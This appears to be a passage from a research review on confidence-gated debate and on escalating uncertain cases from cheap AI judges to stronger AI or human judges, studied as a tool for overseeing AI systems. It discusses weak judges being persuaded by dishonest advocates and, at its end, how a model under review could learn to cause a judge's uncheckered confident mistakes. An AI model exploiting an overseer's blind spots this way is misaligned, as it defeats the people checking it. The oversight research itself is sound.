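Several published systems start a multi-agent debate only when confidence is low, but they use it to improve the models' own answers, not to inform a weaker judge.

The arithmetic of a gate is the same in both settings. Compared with debating every question, a gate gains whatever harm it avoids and loses whatever help it misses:

accuracy with the gate − accuracy with debate on everything = harm avoided − help missed.

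Harm avoided is the share of all questions on which a skipped debate would have changed a right answer to a wrong one, and help missed is the share on which it would have changed a wrong answer to a right one.

These quantities would probably differ in size for debate or consultancy, because models that are trying to agree have no reason to mislead each other. The confidence also comes from a model about as capable as the others in the discussion, so it may be a different signal from a weaker judge's confidence.

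### A threshold on the first answer's confidence

Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Only When Necessary*, describe a system called DOWN, which works as follows.

1. One model answers the question and explains its reasoning. Its confidence is the average probability it gave to each token (word or part of a word) that it wrote. Models that don't reveal these probabilities state a number instead.
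2. If the confidence is above a threshold, the answer is final.
3. Otherwise, two more agents answer the question. All three then see each other's answers and confidence scores, and revise their own.
4. A majority vote, or an extra agent that reads all the responses, settles the final answer.

A question takes six model calls if it goes to a full debate and one if it doesn't, so readers can work out the share of questions debated from the average number of calls. The table gives accuracy for the voting version. MuSR has 756 questions about short stories, such as murder mysteries. StrategyQA has 229 yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, such as whether a hundred thousand cat pictures would fit on a first-generation iPhone.

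| Task and model | One answer | Debate on everything | DOWN | Share debated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 44.6% | 45.5% | 10% |
| MuSR, Ministral 8B | 51.1% | 48.5% | 53.7% | 10% |
| MuSR, GPT-4o-mini | 55.8% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 16% |
| MuSR, Llama 3.3 70B | 56.3% | 57.3% | 57.8% | 0.4% |
| MuSR, Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.8% | 58.7% | 59.4% | 6% |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 70.1% | 71.2% | 31% |
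| StrategyQA, Ministral 8B | 67.7% | 70.7% | 68.1% | 43% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o-mini | 78.2% | 79.0% | 80.8% | 18% |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 1.4% |
| StrategyQA, Qwen 2.5 72B | 78.4% | 79.9% | 77.7% | 33% |

DOWN greatly reduced the number of calls, using between 1.0 and 3.2 per question instead of six, and was still more accurate than debating every question in seven of the ten rows. The accuracy gains are less convincing, because they average almost zero on StrategyQA, and most of the average gain on MuSR comes from Ministral.

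The Llama 3.3 70B rows also show that something besides debate raised the scores. On MuSR, DOWN sent about three questions to debate but got about 11 more right than the single-answer baseline. On StrategyQA, it again debated about three questions and got five more right. Debate could have corrected only about three answers in each case. Perhaps the two set-ups worded the request for a first answer differently. Whatever raised these scores could be inflating the other rows too.

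Eo and colleagues also removed parts of DOWN one at a time, using Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA. The full system got just one more question right than either answering once or debating every question. When the agents could no longer see each other's confidence scores, it got seven fewer right, which was worse than answering once. In this test, sharing confidence scores during the debate mattered more than using them to decide whether to debate.

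Some evidence suggests that the gate avoids harm. With the threshold at 0.9, 87% of the answers that Llama 3.3 70B changed under DOWN went from wrong to right, compared with 40% when it debated everything. The corresponding figures for Qwen were 60% and 50%. But when the agents were a mix of three models, DOWN had the lower share, 53% compared with 69%. These are shares of the changed answers, so they don't show how often debate helped or hurt across all questions.

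### The objection to tuning the threshold

DOWN chooses its threshold from 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. It scores each candidate on accuracy and on how many debates it skips, and subtracts a penalty if accuracy falls too far or if nearly all or nearly none of the debates take place. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) object that this requires knowing the right answers to part of the evaluation data.

The reported accuracy may be too high, because a threshold can suit the test questions by luck. This is a reasonable concern when margins are this small. For Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA, DOWN's lead over a single answer was under half a point, while accuracy ranged from 69.9% to 71.6% across the three thresholds.

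The other worry is that tuning a threshold this way on a new task requires an answer key. This matters less for a gate in front of a judge, because its developer would need some questions with known answers from the intended task anyway, to check that confidence tracks accuracy.

Fan and colleagues also object to relying on confidence at all. They found that wrong answers often had high confidence, and that many hesitant explanations did too.

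### A gate that reads how the answer is written

iMAD (short for intelligent multi-agent debate) looks for doubt in the text of the first answer. It asks the model to answer with reasons, then to argue against its own answer, and finally to choose an answer and state its confidence in both lines of reasoning. A program extracts 41 features from the result, including the confidence scores, the length of the question, the number of hedging words such as "maybe", and the number of contrasting words such as "however". A small neural network turns these into a score between 0 and 1, and a debate takes place if the score is below 0.7.

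The aim is to find wrong answers that debate would correct, but the network's training labels record only whether the first answer was right. Fan and colleagues tried labeling each example by whether debate had corrected the first answer, but this worked poorly. Only 6% to 9% of the examples were corrections, so the network learned to call for debate very rarely. Debates also vary from run to run, so two nearly identical first answers could get opposite labels. This result counts against training a gate directly on benefit, which had worked better in Bouchard's cascades.

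Fan and colleagues trained the network on one set of medical research questions and one set of questions about images. They then tested it on six other datasets, with Gemini 2.0 Flash playing every role. For every question, they got a single answer and also ran a debate, so they could count the results that the skipped debates would have produced. The figures below are percentages of the questions in each dataset, except the last column, which is in percentage points.

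| Dataset | Debated | Harmful debates skipped | Useful debates missed | Gain over debating everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 13.5 | 4.9 of 6.6 | 4.8 of 11.9 | +0.1 |
| MMLU (professional exams) | 7.5 | 3.2 of 4.2 | 3.5 of 6.9 | −0.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.9 | 11.3 of 14.0 | 2.9 of 19.1 | +8.4 |
| OKVQA (images and outside knowledge) | 4.4 | 2.8 of 3.4 | 2.3 of 4.9 | +0.5 |
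| VQA-v2 (everyday images) | 7.2 | 5.3 of 5.7 | 4.9 of 9.2 | +0.3 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 10.1 | 3.6 of 4.5 | 2.2 of 7.9 | +1.4 |

The gate skipped at least 74% of the harmful debates on every dataset, but it also skipped between 15% and 53% of the useful ones. On MedQA, MMLU, OKVQA and VQA-v2 the two effects nearly cancel, so the gate mainly saves computation. MedQA questions took an average of 1,300 tokens with iMAD and 4,034 when every question was debated.

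GSM8K is the exception, and the result is somewhat suspect. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved only 71.3% of these problems with a single answer, but in a study described below, it solved 88.4% of GSM-Symbolic, a set of variations on the same kind of problem. A weak baseline and an unusually harmful debate leave a gate more errors to fix. When Fan and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with GPT-5 nano and Qwen 3.0, gating beat debating every problem by 0.6 and 0.8 points.

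### Finding the answers that debate will change

In the counts from Gemini, iMAD's gate was also good at picking out errors that debate could correct. Debate corrected between 86% and 100% of the wrong answers the gate sent to it, depending on the dataset, but would have corrected only 25% to 38% of those the gate held back. Hu and colleagues did not find this pattern when they used disagreement among samples as the trigger.

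Debate was also more likely to turn a right answer wrong if the gate had sent it to debate. On MedQA, debate turned 31% of the right answers that the gate sent wrong, and would have done the same to 7% of those it held back. The same pattern appears on all six datasets. The gate therefore seems to have found questions on which debate changes the answer, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong. This helped overall because most of the answers it sent were wrong.

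Fan and colleagues' explanation is that coherent but mistaken reasoning is hard to correct, while hesitant reasoning is easier to change. If that is also true of judges, an unsure judge would be easier for both honest and dishonest advocates to persuade. Starting a debate only when the judge is unsure would then concentrate debates in the cases where the quality of the arguments matters most. The iMAD results don't show how that would turn out, because none of its debaters had to defend a wrong answer.

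The accuracy gains with the two other models are also hard to explain, because iMAD used so few extra tokens. With Qwen 3.0 on MMLU, debating every question took about 150,000 tokens per question, while iMAD took only about 400 more than a single answer. That is enough to debate about 0.3% of the questions at average length, yet iMAD's accuracy was 3.9 points higher than that of a single answer. The same mismatch appears on all six datasets with both models. Either the debates that iMAD started were far shorter than average, or arguing against its own answer helped the model before any debate began. In the second case, the improvement would take few tokens, but less of it would be due to the gate.

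### Two other triggers

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LASE. One model, the leader, answers first. LASE checks only the tokens that make up the answer itself, and brings in other models if any of those tokens had a low probability or if the leader's probabilities were widely spread at any point. This avoids a weakness in DOWN's average, where a fluent explanation can hide doubt about the word that determines the answer.

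Other agents help the leader one at a time. The first challenges the leader's answer, the next offers support, and a third may act as an expert. The leader revises its answer after each response and stops as soon as its confidence is high enough.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% with one answer, 74.8% with a conventional debate on every problem and 87.2% with LASE, which used about a tenth of the debate's tokens. With GPT-4.1 mini, the three scores were 73.0%, 73.8% and 74.2%, so the benefit depends heavily on the model. LASE differs from the conventional debate in both structure and gate, and the main comparison doesn't include LASE without the gate, so it doesn't isolate the gate's effect. Some of LASE's discussions with Gemini must have corrected errors, because avoiding harmful debates could not alone have raised the score 7.2 points above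 that of a single answer.

Yoa and colleagues also prove that LASE improves on a single answer, under certain assumptions. The guaranteed gain is

P(unsure) × *ρ* × *δ*,

where P(unsure) is the share of questions on which the leader asks for help, *ρ* is the chance that a helper has the right answer, and *δ* is how much the leader's accuracy rises when one does. The proof assumes that when no helper has the right answer, the leader does no worse on average than it would have done alone.

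That assumption rules out most of the harm a gate is supposed to prevent. In tests on MATH-500, about half of the leader's answers were right even when the probability of their least certain token was below 50%, so a mistaken helper could turn many right answers into wrong ones. The guarantee also can't extend to debate before a judge. When there are two options, one debater always defends the right answer, but the other argues against it, and nothing ensures that the judge's accuracy will rise by any *δ*.

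*SELENE* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a different trigger. Several agents answer the question, explain their reasoning and state their confidence. They then debate if their explanations differ too much in meaning, or if their stated confidence differs too much from the probability the model gave to the answer.

The second condition is an odd one for a gate. If the agents all agree on an answer, say they are unsure, and have low probabilities, there is no mismatch and SELENE skips the debate. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that a low mismatch can mean shared uncertainty, but their rule treats it the same as shared confidence. This makes the trigger a poor fit for a judge that honestly reports being unsure.

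SELENE's gate cut the compute used for debate from 3.7 times that of a single answer to 1.4 times on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and to 1.8 times on CosmosQA, which tests common sense. On the questions where the gate skipped debate, accuracy fell from 83.6% with full debate to 82.1% on BoolQ, and from 74.8% to 73.2% on CosmosQA. Those questions don't appear to have been especially easy, since full debate scored about the same on them as on the whole of each dataset.

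SELENE as a whole still beat full debate by 1.1 points on BoolQ and 1.2 on CosmosQA. The improvement seems to come from a new judging step, which scores each answer three times against reworded or partial evidence and gives more weight to stable scores. The gate saved money but reduced accuracy, and the better judging more than made up for that loss.

### Whether a vote would do as well

Debate gives a model more attempts at a question, so some of its benefit may come from the extra attempts rather than the discussion. Comparing debate with a vote among independent answers is a simple way to check.

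The LASE evaluation comes closest to a comparison at equal token use. Yoa and colleagues ran LASE five times on each MATH-500 problem and took a vote among the results. This used 5,400 tokens per problem and scored 88.0%, while an ordinary vote among seven samples used 5,200 tokens and scored 86.4%. The difference is eight problems out of 500, which is encouraging but small. A single run of LASE also beat the ordinary vote by four problems, using about a fifth of the tokens.

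DOWN and iMAD were each compared with votes that used more compute than they did. DOWN beat a vote among nine samples on four of the five models on MuSR, and iMAD beat a vote among five samples on all six of its datasets. Both papers report a default sampling temperature of zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. If the votes used that setting, their samples varied little, and beating them is weaker evidence for the two systems. SELENE scored about four to five points more than a vote, but Verma and colleagues don't report how much compute the vote used.

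A fairer comparison would be a gated vote, which would use the same trigger but have an unsure model draw several more samples instead of starting a debate. If a gated vote did as well as a gated debate, the discussion itself would add nothing. None of these four papers seems to include that test.

The equivalent here would be to let an unsure judge think again, or answer several times, without hearing any advocates. That comparison would show whether an improvement came from the advocates' arguments or only from the judge's extra effort.

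### The closest tests of a gate in front of a judge

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a separate judge answers first and its confidence determines whether it then hears a debate or a consultant. Two of the experiments above come fairly close, because they start a debate between opposed agents only when a condition is met, and another agent decides the outcome.

In a side experiment, Eo and colleagues added a confidence gate to an existing procedure in which two agents take opposing positions and a moderator picks the better answer or asks for another round. They tested it on the 229 StrategyQA questions.

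| Model | One answer | Opposed debate on everything | Opposed debate with a gate | Debates skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 79.0% | 79.9% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78.4% | 73.8% | 76.9% | 52% |

The gate recovered some of the accuracy that opposed debate had lost, two questions' worth for Llama and seven for Qwen. But the gated system still did worse than a single answer with no debate, so the gate did not make debate worth using here. Comparing the gated system only with debate on every question would not have shown this.

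The other system is iMAD, whose debates are more like those a judge would hear. One debater starts by defending the first answer. The second looks for problems with it and can propose an alternative. After each round, a judge either picks a side or asks for another round, up to a limit of five. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, iMAD beat a single answer by 2.0 to 13.5 points on the six datasets, and roughly matched or beat debating every question.

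However, the same model wrote the first answer, argued both sides and judged the debate, so the judge was no weaker than the debaters. The debaters could also agree with each other or change sides, so a wrong answer might end up with no one defending it. That would make the judge's task much easier than if one debater always defended the wrong answer. The gate also measured hesitation in the first answer, before the judge had formed a view.

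SELENE also has a separate judging step, but its judge scores each final answer against the evidence without reading the debate. A persuasive argument can therefore turn a right verdict into a wrong one only indirectly, by changing the agents' answers.

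## Systems that pass uncertain cases to another judge

A confidence gate can send an uncertain case to another judge instead of to a debate. The second judge decides alone and usually doesn't see the earlier verdict. Nobody argues for an answer, so this kind of system tests routing without the effects of argument. Escalation still has a help rate and a hurt rate, because the new judge can also be wrong.

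The results depend heavily on who the other judge is. Systems that pass uncertain cases from a cheap AI judge to a stronger AI have worked well. Systems that pass them from an AI to ordinary people gained a little in one study and almost nothing in two later ones.

### A chain of AI judges with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method with a statistical guarantee. Its judges compare two AI-written texts and pick the better one. A verdict counts as right if it matches the choice of most human annotators. The judges form a chain from cheapest to most expensive. In the main experiments, these were Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

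1. The cheapest judge gives a verdict and a confidence.
2. If the confidence reaches that judge's threshold, the verdict stands.
3. Otherwise the next judge in the chain decides afresh, with a threshold of its own.
4. If even the last judge falls short of its threshold, the system gives no verdict.

The user picks the highest acceptable error rate, *α*, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, *δ*. The method then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, that

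P(verdict matches the human majority | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − *α*.

The method chooses thresholds using a few hundred cases with human labels. For each candidate threshold, it counts how many verdicts the judge would give and how many would be wrong. It then calculates an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true error rate at which so few mistakes would still have a probability of at least *δ*. The threshold passes only if this bound is no higher than *α*.

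Suppose *α* and *δ* are both 10%. A judge with 5 mistakes in 100 verdicts has an upper bound of about 9.1% and passes. A judge with 2 mistakes in 50 verdicts has a lower observed error rate, but it fails because the smaller sample raises its bound to about 10.3%.

Testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The method therefore tests them in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first failure. It can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which happens with probability at most *δ*.

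Jung and colleagues checked the guarantee on 1,000 random splits of their data. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people, their method met the target in 90.8% of runs. A simpler method, which used GPT-4 as the only judge and chose the threshold by the observed error rate, met it in 47.5%. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the figures were 91.0% and 54.4%. A success rate near half is expected for the simpler method, because it picks the loosest threshold that meets the target on the sample, so the true error rate is about as likely to be too high as acceptable.

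The guarantee covers only the cases that the system judges. The system gave no verdict on 44% of the summaries and 37% of the conversations, and one that calls for debate would have to handle those cases. A developer could use the method to limit errors among the direct answers that a gate accepts, but this would not show whether debate works on the rest.

Some of the cases the system declined to judge may have no clear answer for a debate to find. When Jung and colleagues collected extra human labels for the conversations, an average of 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on the declined cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases the system judged.

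The method works with any reasonable measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves more cases undecided. Jung and colleagues showed the judge a few preferences from one human annotator, asked for its verdict, and repeated this with other annotators' preferences. Averaging the resulting probabilities raised GPT-4's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 on one benchmark.

### A cheap judge backed by a stronger one

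Many uses require a verdict on every case, so the last judge's answer has to be final even when that judge is unsure. Li and colleagues built such a system from GPT-6 Astra and JEV, the inexpensive judge whose confidence they had measured. JEV judges each pair of responses in both orders, and the system averages its probabilities. If the average reaches the threshold, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the pair without access to JEV's verdict.

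The researchers set a threshold of 0.9 using 96 pairs and applied it to 1,610 others. The gate escalated 31% of these, including 85% of the pairs JEV had judged wrongly. The combined system was right on 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone and 90.9% for JEV alone, and it cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone.

They later ran the system on 570 pairs from two new sources, having fixed the whole plan before they called any model. One source was PPE, which pairs right and wrong answers to questions in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. The other was a set of JudgeBench responses that the study had not used before.

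| Pairs | JEV alone | Combined | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, new responses (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

On the new sources, the combined system exactly matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it escalated 74% of the pairs to do so and saved only a quarter of the fee. JEV was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6 on these sources, so the gate could safely accept fewer of its verdicts.

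The advantage over GPT-6 in the 1,610 pairs came entirely from RewardBench, where the two judges are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Of the full 1,500 RewardBench pairs, only JEV was right on 60 and only GPT-6 was right on 54. An oracle router would therefore have gained 3.6 points over JEV. The actual gate gained about 0.9 points, a quarter of that.

The evidence that the gate saves money is stronger than the evidence that it improves on GPT-6. When Li and colleagues reran the system live on 510 of the same pairs, over half of them from JudgeBench, it scored 0.6 points below GPT-6, a difference that was not statistically significant.

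A gate also can't correct mistakes that both judges make. JEV got 75 of the 350 original JudgeBench pairs wrong when given each pair in one order, and GPT-6 got 15 of those 75 wrong too.

### Why a lower confidence bound is safer

Li and colleagues chose the 0.9 threshold for the 1,610 pairs with what they call the point rule. They replayed the gate on 96 labeled pairs at each candidate threshold and took the loosest one that lost no more than two percentage points to GPT-6. The rule worked with GPT-6 but failed when GPT-5.6 was the stronger judge. It gave a threshold of 0.7, which lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the labeled pairs came from JudgeBench, too few to reveal the problem.

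For the new sources, they used a stricter rule.

1. Run both judges on about 100 labeled cases from the intended work.
2. For each candidate threshold, give a case +1 if the combined system is right and the stronger judge alone is wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise.
3. Calculate the average score *d̄*, its standard deviation *s*, and the lower bound *d̄* − 1.645 × *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of cases.
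4. Choose the loosest threshold with a lower bound of at least −0.02. If none passes, escalate everything.

The number 1.645 makes this a one-sided 95% bound. If the true loss were more than two points, a sample should pass only about 5% of the time.

The PPE labels show the difference between the rules. At a threshold of 0.9, the combined system lost two of the 100 cases to GPT-6 and gained none back. Its average score was −0.02, so it just passed the point rule. But *s* was about 0.14, which gives a lower bound of

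−0.02 − 1.645 × 0.14/√100 ≈ −0.043.

The true loss could plausibly be as large as 4.3 points, so this threshold failed the stricter rule. The threshold under that rule was 0.95, at which the system lost nothing.

Li and colleagues compared the rules by repeatedly drawing labeled samples from their 1,850 preference pairs. In 40% to 50% of draws, the point rule selected a gate that lost more than two points. More labels didn't lower this rate because the rule still selects the loosest threshold that appears to use up the whole allowance. With 96 labels, the lower-bound rule failed in about 5% of draws. Setting separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench reduced this to 0.6%.

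The stricter thresholds were safer but cost more. On the 570 new pairs, a threshold of 0.9 would have cut the fee from 75.5% to 62% of GPT-6's and lost 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

The formula also understates the uncertainty when the combined system and the stronger judge do equally well on all 100 cases, because *s* and the lower bound are then both zero. Yet a system that loses 3% of cases overall would show no losses in about one in twenty samples of that size. The bound that Jung and colleagues use avoids this problem because it is calculated from the exact probability of each number of mistakes.

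The same method would work for a gate that decides which questions go to debate. The developer would compare the gated system with debate on every question, and separately with direct answering.

### When the cheap judge is weak

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran a similar experiment in which three cheap judges passed uncertain cases to Claude Opus 5.5. Two of them, a newer version of JEV and Perplexity's pplx-decider, are strong for their cost, and the third, Kev-4B, is a small open model. Subramanian set each threshold for escalating on 30% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. LLMBar, one of the benchmarks, tests whether a judge can tell which response follows an instruction.

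| Benchmark and cheap judge | Cheap judge alone | Combined | Opus alone | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Kev-4B | 78.2% | 91.0% | 91.7% | 80% |
| LLMBar, JEV | 87.5% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 10% |
| LLMBar, pplx-decider | 90.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 17% |
| JudgeBench, Kev-4B | 65.3% | 89.5% | 94.4% | 67% |
| JudgeBench, JEV | 81.5% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 60% |
| JudgeBench, pplx-decider | 81.5% | 91.5% | 94.4% | 41% |

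With Kev-4B, the gate escalated most cases on both benchmarks and still scored five points below Opus on JudgeBench. Kev-4B makes more mistakes than the two stronger judges, and its confidence is less useful for telling which verdicts are wrong. Across five benchmarks, its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81, compared with 0.71 to 0.90 for the stronger judges. Kev-4B also changed its verdict on 39% of JudgeBench pairs when the two responses were swapped, and the gate escalated every such pair.

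Kev-4B's confidence was still of some use. Escalating the same share of JudgeBench cases at random would have given 84.9% accuracy instead of 89.5%.

This is a little discouraging for debate as a method of oversight, because the judge is usually weaker than the systems it checks. If a judge is weak enough to need debate, the gate may have to call for it most of the time. The gate would then skip few debates and so prevent few harmful ones.

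Even a strong cheap judge can be given a bad threshold. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, JEV's gate escalated nothing and scored 8.5 points below Opus. The 78 questions used to set the threshold happened to be easier than the test questions. Subramanian had chosen the loosest threshold whose observed accuracy was within one point of Opus's, another version of the point rule. A lower-bound rule would probably have rejected that threshold, because 78 questions are too few to show that two judges who disagree fairly often are within a point of each other.

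### From an AI to human judges

Three studies have tested combining AI and human verdicts. Rishub Jain was a lead researcher on all three, so they share many methods, which makes their results easier to compare. In each, an AI and a group of people judged the same cases separately, and the researchers then worked out whose verdict to use, based mainly on the AI's confidence. A gate that decides when to call on debate would instead use the confidence of the judge who then hears the arguments.

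Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, each with a trusted label of accurate or inaccurate. The AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the majority answer, and its confidence was the share of the 50 judgments that agreed with that answer. About five or six paid participants also checked each sentence, using their own web searches.

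The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the human majority on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdict on just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, significantly higher than the AI's accuracy alone.

Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold because accuracy was near its peak there, and they measured the 1.6-point gain on the same sentences, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. It is unlikely to be entirely luck, because a range of other thresholds below 74% also gave higher accuracy than the AI.

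In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried to extend this result beyond fact-checking. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, long documents, facts and detecting deception. They dropped one source because the AI, GPT-5-mini, already answered 98% of its questions correctly, and they used some of the remaining questions to set thresholds. On the other 952, the best routing method scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

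That gain amounts to about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their experiment had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents, lies by AI models and biased answers. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and a vote among three people on 62.5%. On 12.7% of the questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so an oracle router, which sends each question to people whenever only they would get it right, would reach 78.0%.

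Real routers achieved almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, correction formula, AI model and type of human judgment. For each combination, they used the routing policy that did best on the test questions, which favors the routers. The average result was still 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

| Study | AI alone | Human vote | Routing compared with the better source |
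|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | +1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | +0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) | 65.3% | 62.5% | −0.3 points, averaged over all combinations |

The standard in the last row is demanding because the better source can differ between datasets. The routers used policies fitted to several datasets at once, but had to beat the better source on each one.

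### Why people added so little

The gain from routing is the share of cases sent to people multiplied by how much better people do than the AI on those cases. In Jain and colleagues' study, people received 14.6% of the sentences and did 10.8 points better on them, for an overall gain of 1.6 points. Whether the alternative would do better matters more than how unsure the AI is, as with the best rule for calling a debate.

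In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were usually less accurate than the AI on the cases it was unsure about. The researchers set aside the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. On the test portion of these questions, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people 28.4%. The participants were not experts, and some questions required graduate-level science, so expert judges might have done better.

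Routing also had less room to improve accuracy, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the deception tasks, where human and AI mistakes differed more, the AI's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50).

Shi and colleagues had more disagreement to work with, partly because they chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. They did this because a nearly perfect AI leaves little for people to correct. This choice makes the gap between the AI and an oracle router larger than it would be on ordinary work.

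Even so, human and AI mistakes overlapped a good deal. If they had been unrelated, people would have been right and Sonnet wrong on about 22% of the questions, but this happened on only 12.7%. On a scale where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical ones, the overlap was 0.41 between people and an AI, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. People therefore offered more independent corrections than another AI of similar ability did.

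People would have corrected about 37% of Sonnet's wrong answers, but they would also have replaced about 24% of its right answers with wrong ones. If these rates were the same at every level of Sonnet's confidence, asking people would improve accuracy only when Sonnet's chance of being right was below about 61%.

Escalating too often would do much less harm with GPT-6 as JEV's backup. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors and would have overturned only 9 of its 275 correct verdicts. By the same calculation, escalating was worthwhile unless JEV was at least about 96% likely to be right. The judges that Carro and colleagues tested with debate spanned nearly the same range.

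When the backup is no better than the original judge, routing helps only if the confidence scores are good at identifying the original judge's mistakes, and here they were mediocre. The AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. It was 0.64 for agreement among the human judges, so even a unanimous human vote was a fairly weak sign that people should overrule the AI. On RewardBench, where JEV and GPT-6 are also about equally accurate, JEV's AUROC was 0.88 and routing did help.

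But a mediocre AUROC doesn't fully explain the missing gain. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.73 allows a threshold that sends half of Sonnet's errors to people along with about 19% of its right answers. If people did as well on those questions as they do on average, routing would gain

0.5 × 12.7 − 0.19 × 15.5 ≈ 3.4 points.

(The 15.5 is the percentage of all questions on which Sonnet was right and people were wrong.)

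The most likely reason for the shortfall is that people do worse than average on the questions where Sonnet is unsure, as they did in the study by Xu and colleagues. The AUROCs may also overstate how well the confidence scores work. Shi and colleagues measured them on 1,936 questions pooled from seven datasets, so higher confidence on easy datasets than on hard ones could raise the AUROC even if confidence didn't separate right from wrong answers within any dataset. The average result also includes confidence measures that may have been worse than Sonnet's stated confidence.

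Shi and colleagues also trained more elaborate routers on the internal activity of Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model. Some of these learned directly which source had been right on past questions, but none consistently beat the better source alone.

### Assistance that repeats the AI's mistakes

All three studies also gave some of the human judges help from an AI. This makes the studies more like debate, although none of the assistants had an opponent or an incentive to defend a wrong answer.

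Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers with a short reason for each, in random order and with no indication of Sonnet's ranking. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall human accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the divided task.

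Those averages don't show how much the help changed which questions people got right. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's three answers. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided task. On the questions the models got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's. With help, people agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

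Any gate had less room to improve results when people had seen Sonnet's three answers. An oracle router choosing between Sonnet and people could improve on Sonnet by up to 12.7 points when the people were unassisted, but only by up to about 7 when they had seen the answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of the groups does not establish that the help caused the differences.

Showing people the right answer wasn't enough to make them choose it. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of its other two was right, people choosing from all three picked the right one 11% of the time on a set of AI lies and 16% on a set about emotional understanding. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so perhaps Sonnet gave more convincing reasons for it. In a debate, an opponent would attack those reasons, but these experiments don't show whether that would have helped.

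Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of the same pattern. Showing people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the model was least confident. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had already got right, and the gain on those it got wrong was not statistically significant. Dividing the task into parts gave no benefit on the deception questions. Given a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving a user about gardening, GPT-5-mini would write smaller questions about gardening but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

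Giving people evidence worked better. Jain and colleagues tested ten versions of their fact-checking assistant on the sentences that the gate sent to people. When the assistant showed its verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and quotations from sources, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose to 91.3%, about 38 more correct verdicts than when the gate sent sentences to people without an assistant.

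As the participants gained practice at fact-checking, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them toward an answer became harmful. A threshold chosen for inexperienced judges could therefore be wrong for the same judges once they have more practice.

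## Confident mistakes and the incentives a gate creates

A confidence gate leaves the judge's confident mistakes uncorrected. If a developer also uses the verdicts to train the model under review, that model can learn to cause more of these mistakes.

### What passes the gate unchecked

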